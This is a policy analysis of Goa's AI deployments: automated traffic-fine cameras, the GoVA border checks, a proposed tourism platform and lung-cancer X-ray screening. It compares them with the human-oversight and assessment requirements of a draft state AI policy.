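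Beltech AI, a Bengaluru company, is installing the cameras under a public-private partnership run by the state's Public Works Department. The full plan covers 92 sites. An earlier AI system at the Merces junction near Panaji stopped working soon after its launch in March 2023 and stayed off for nearly three years, according to The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance hits early technical glitches* (2026).

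The Goan's *Smart challans coming; 9 road violations to be auto-detected in Phase-1* (2026) describes how the new system is meant to work:

1. A camera films the traffic, and software looks for offences such as riding without a helmet, using a phone or driving on the wrong side of the road.
2. The software reads the vehicle's number plate and saves a photo or video as evidence.
3. It looks up the plate in VAHAN, the central government's vehicle database, and checks for other problems such as expired insurance.
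4. It combines all the offences into one e-challan, an electronic notice of a fine.
5. The offender gets a text message within three days and a paper copy within 15.
6. The offender has 45 days to pay the fine or contest it on a website.

The fine for riding without a helmet is ₹1,000. The fine for using a phone while driving is ₹1,000 the first time and ₹10,000 after that, so a driver who pays a mistaken first fine to avoid trouble could be fined ₹10,000 for a later offence. The text message goes to the phone number registered for the vehicle. For a rented scooter, this is normally the owner's number, and the tourist who was riding it may have gone home before the owner sees the message.

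Nobody seems to check fines before they go out. Goemkarponn, a local news site, reported in June that the system would issue fines "without the need for manual intervention". Pudhari News reported in July that the state was holding back fines until the whole process was automatic. It is unclear who decides contested fines.

### Detections, fines and mistakes

The state missed three target dates for starting the fines: the end of February, June and 1 July. Officials blamed the later delays on the need to raise public awareness, but the first trial had exposed faults in the software. The software had issued test fines to owners of new vehicles for not having a pollution certificate, which a vehicle doesn't need in its first year. When an owner got the first certificate slightly late, the software also issued a fine for the exempt year.

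A source told The Goan that the tests were complete and the system had all its certificates by June (*Goa gears up for high-tech blitz on traffic violations*, 2026). The rules allow police to use only approved devices. The Goan reported in April that Goa's speed guns and body-worn cameras had received formal approval only in February, after most of the disputed enforcement had taken place. Publishing the AI cameras' certificates would help prevent a similar dispute.

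The pollution certificate errors came from misreading vehicle records and the rules about them, not images. Such errors are harder for an owner to spot, because a photo can show that a rider was wearing a helmet but not whether the insurance was valid. Telangana's welfare system had a similar weakness, because officials trusted a database that linked people to the wrong cars.

| Period in 2026 | Offences detected | Fines issued |
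|---|---|---|
| Worst day of the June trial | About 52,000 | None |
| 15 July, first day of official operation | 23,255 | 17 |
| 1 August, first day of full fines | – | 23 |
| 2 August | – | 116 |
| 3 August | – | 224 |
| 1 to 9 August | – | About 2,500 |
| Total reported on 2 September | 1,041,958 | 5,684 |

The July figures come from The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance flags 35K violations in 48 hours* (2026), and the daily August figures come from the same paper's *AI traffic surveillance sees gradual rise in challans, violations below trial-phase levels* (2026). The nine-day figure is from Pudhari's Marathi report *गोव्यात AI कॅमेऱ्यांचा दणका!*, and the total is from The Navhind Times' *State’s AI camera system detects over 10.41 lakh traffic violations* (2026).

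Only about one detection in 183 led to a fine. The other 182 weren't necessarily mistakes, since the total probably includes weeks when the state was deliberately issuing few or no fines. But something other than detection decides who is fined, and the state should explain what it is. Drivers have some protection if software discards the doubtful cases, but if officials choose which offences to pursue, drivers need to know that the choice is fair.

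The number of fines also fell, from about 280 a day in the first nine days of August to roughly 140 a day for the rest of the month. By comparison, traffic police booked 86,216 offences between January and May, or about 570 a day, according to The Goan (2026).

An officer who spent one minute on each fine could have reviewed a typical August day's fines in about three hours. Reviewing all the million detections at that speed would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, so it makes sense for software to sort them first. If the state starts to fine most of the drivers it detects, it will need either a larger review team or much better evidence that the software is accurate.

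The state doesn't appear to have published how many fines drivers have contested or how many it has cancelled, which would help to show how accurate the AI cameras are. Residents of Navelim, a village in South Goa, objected to the location of a camera near the church because they feared it would worsen congestion, according to Herald Goa's *Navelim Residents Oppose AI Camera Near Church, Raise Traffic Congestion Concerns* (2026).

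### Are the cameras making roads safer?

Officials say compliance with traffic rules has improved. One told The Goan that it was nearly 80 per cent better than in June (*Beware! AI-enabled traffic challans go live from today*, 2026). On 11 August the transport minister, Mauvin Godinho, said violations had fallen from thousands to "a few hundred".

Godinho's figure appears to be the number of fines, not offences. An 80 per cent drop from the June peak would still leave about 10,000 detections a day, and detections are unlikely to have fallen from that level to a few hundred in under two weeks. On 15 July, the system issued 17 fines for more than 23,000 detections, so a low number of fines is weak evidence of how people drive.

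There may still have been a real improvement, since detections had more than halved between the worst day in June and 15 July, before the state had fined almost anyone. But June and July are monsoon months with fewer tourists, and a single peak day is a poor baseline. A better test would be to compare crashes at the 26 junctions with crashes at the planned sites that don't have cameras yet.

Godinho's other reason for going ahead was that a road safety committee set up by the Supreme Court had told Goa to enforce traffic law through technology, and the state could face action if it didn't, according to The Goan's *No more grace* (2026). The Navhind Times' *‘Adopt AI, data tools to cut road deaths in Goa’* (2026) reported that the committee also wanted Goa to analyse its accident data better. The comparison of junctions would be a good place to start.

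The fines go into a Road Safety Fund, which somewhat supports the government's statement that it isn't trying to raise revenue. Beltech's payment terms are less clear. The state should publish them, because paying the company per fine would reward it for false flags, just as paying a welfare vendor per beneficiary removed would reward wrongful removals.

### The cameras and the draft's safeguards

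The system fines drivers and adjusts traffic lights to the number of waiting vehicles. A department can't easily separate the two jobs, so the draft's high-risk tier, which covers police tools, should apply to the whole system.

In a note on Delhi's traffic cameras, the Government of Goa's draft requires a Human Oversight Plan and a way to complain about automated enforcement. The table compares the cameras with the draft's requirements.

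| Requirement in the draft | What is known about the cameras |
|---|---|
| Approved AI Impact Assessment | No published assessment found |
| Human Oversight Plan | No published plan found |
| Model and data documents filed with the IT department | Not known |
| Security and logging that meet the state standard | Photo or video evidence for each fine, but no published standard found |
| Human review and explanation of adverse decisions | No check described before the fine |
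| A way to complain | 45 days to contest the fine on a website |

The cameras clearly meet only the last requirement. They may partly meet the logging requirement, because drivers can see the recorded offence. The state could also have completed an assessment without publishing it.

None of this broke the policy's rules, because the state chose Beltech before it published the draft, and the fines began almost three months before the policy's launch. But the draft was public when the fines started, and the IT department had proposed human review as a general rule for decisions that go against someone. The Transport Department could have adopted that rule voluntarily.

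The draft also gives mining companies more protection than drivers. An official must confirm a mining breach before any enforcement, but drivers are covered only by the general rule on adverse decisions, which could arguably allow a review after the fine. The larger sums in mining cases partly justify this difference, but mining companies have lawyers, and a ₹1,000 fine may cost a delivery rider several days' earnings.

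On 11 August, ten days after full fines began, Godinho called the rollout "a sort of trial", according to The Goan's *AI camera rollout still on 'trial'* (2026). The draft has no exemption for trials of high-risk systems that affect the public, and it shouldn't have one for a trial in which people pay fines. Godinho also said that 29 more sites would follow. The Navhind Times' *‘AI traffic system to cover entire Goa by Jan 2027’* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date for statewide coverage, though 55 sites would still be well short of the 92 planned.

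### Vehicle checks at the state border

Goa had already tried automatic fines at its borders with the Goa Vehicle Authentication system (GoVA). The system scans number plates at checkposts to find expired insurance, unpaid tax and problems with permits or fitness certificates. The state introduced it at Mollem, on the road to Karnataka, in October 2025 and later extended it to three more posts, according to The Navhind Times' *Patradevi, Pollem, Keri checkposts get GoVA traffic enforcement tech*.

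After the extension, some drivers received fines even though border staff had cleared their vehicles. After protests, the state suspended the system at some posts, and for a time only Mollem was operating. The Navhind Times' *AI vehicle checking system faces flak over challan errors* reported that most complaints came from owners of vehicles registered in Karnataka, Maharashtra and Telangana. Gaps in the data that Goa received probably caused many of the errors. Owners had seven days to correct a discrepancy or pay, which is very little time for a lorry driver whose paperwork is in another state.

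Goa Police appointed the contractor with help from Infotech, the agency that is supposed to enforce the AI policy through tenders, according to Info Tech Corporation of Goa's *GoVA Goa Vehicle Authentication System*. GoVA's problems show that a useful clause would require the contractor to test the system on vehicles from other states before it issues any fines. They don't show that the draft's standard clauses would fail, because those clauses didn't exist at the time of the purchase.

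### The tourism platform

In July 2026 the Tourism Department asked for proposals for an "integrated sovereign AI-driven experience tourism platform and infrastructure", which is meant to personalise visitors' trips. The Navhind Times reported that the project also includes two 45-metre boats, each for about 200 passengers, with holograms, virtual-reality storytelling, traditional food and "intelligent visitor management systems".

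The winning company would finance, build, run and maintain the project as a public-private partnership. This would spare the state much of the initial cost, but the company would have to earn its money back, which it could do through boat tickets and commission on hotel bookings. If the company earns commission, the state's tourism app may recommend the hotels that pay the most, or send people to a beach that is already full. That would conflict with the state's plan to limit visitor numbers.

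It is unclear who would hold the data. "Sovereign" usually means that a government keeps control of data and computing, but companies use the word loosely. A platform that plans trips could learn where people stay, what they spend and whom they travel with. The contract should give the state ownership of those records, forbid the company from selling them and require it to delete or return them when the partnership ends.

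The department appears not to have signed a contract by early December. It invited bids before the policy's launch, so it couldn't have been required to include the policy's tender clauses at that stage. There is no sign of a published impact assessment. The delay may be useful because, if the department hasn't chosen a bidder, it can still amend the terms or start again. Once a contract is signed, adding a right to audit would need the company's agreement.

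The draft's safeguards might not help much. It classes crowd management as medium-risk, a tier with no conditions of its own, and trip recommendations don't clearly fit any tier. For this project, the DPDP Act and a carefully written contract would probably protect visitors better than the policy.

### Goa Medical College and the health centres

On 23 November 2026, three days after the cabinet approved the policy, Pudhari News reported that Goa Medical College would soon have AI-based treatment facilities. It is unclear what the new systems will do, when the college will buy them or who will supervise them.

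The college already uses AI for a narrower purpose, to look for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. The software, from the Indian company Qure.ai, checks X-rays that doctors have ordered for other reasons, such as suspected pneumonia. By February 2026 it had screened 108,474 X-rays at 17 centres, including the college, according to The Goan's *Govt to make AI screening mandatory with chest X-rays in public hospitals*.

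The Goan reported that the software had flagged about 1,600 suspected cases. Doctors had confirmed 20 of them as lung cancer, and all 20 patients had started treatment. The software therefore flagged about one X-ray in 68, and about one flag in 80 had led to a cancer diagnosis. Some of the other patients may still have been waiting for tests or may have had another disease that needed treatment.

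One confirmed cancer for every 80 flags can be a reasonable rate if a radiologist then takes another look. It is harder to justify if every flagged patient gets a CT scan, with its cost, radiation and anxious wait. At the same rates, the government's target of 200,000 screenings by December would produce about 2,950 flags and 37 confirmed cancers.

The health department also said that the software had cut the time to diagnosis by more than half. That could matter a lot for lung cancer, which doctors often find late. But these figures don't show how many cancers the software missed. The state could find out by checking hospital records for lung cancer patients whose earlier X-rays the software hadn't flagged.

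The X-ray software would be high-risk under the draft, but its use seems to comply with the rule that doctors make every diagnosis, since they confirm the suspected cases it flags. The greater risk is that a busy doctor will treat an unflagged X-ray as clear. A Human Oversight Plan should specify who reads unflagged X-rays, particularly if the government makes AI screening mandatory with every chest X-ray, as planned.

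The college also has an AI lab where doctors practise for emergencies such as a cardiac arrest or a complicated birth, according to Herald Goa's *GMC’s AI lab gives doctors a dress rehearsal for the real deal* (2026). The risk is probably low because no patient is involved.

The health department introduced the X-ray software before the draft came out, and the training lab was open before the policy's launch, so the safeguards applied to neither. There is no sign of a published impact assessment for either. If the college buys the new treatment facilities after the state notifies the policy, and the final text keeps the draft's conditions, any diagnostic or triage tool among them will need an approved assessment before doctors use it on patients.

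### Applying the rules to systems already running

The draft doesn't explain how its four conditions apply to high-risk systems already in service. The conditions apply when a department puts a system into service, so the Transport Department could argue that its cameras never need an assessment because they went into service in August.

A good rule would require an assessment the next time a department expands a system, renews its contract or substantially changes its software. Switching the cameras off until their assessment is complete would be excessive if they are preventing crashes. Under this rule, they would need an assessment almost immediately because of the 29 new sites. Making X-ray screening mandatory would also count as an expansion.

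Infotech's role also needs clarifying. The Public Works Department is running the camera project and the Tourism Department issued its own request for proposals. In both cases a private partner supplies much more than software, so officials may not think of the project as an IT purchase. The final policy should state that the AI clauses apply to public-private partnerships whichever department runs the tender.

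The assessment of the cameras could begin with evidence the state already has. Officials could draw a random sample of 1,000 detections from August, have two people judge each image without seeing the software's result, and check the vehicle records separately. Two people could probably finish in a week, and the state would have an error rate to publish before it starts issuing fines from the next cameras.
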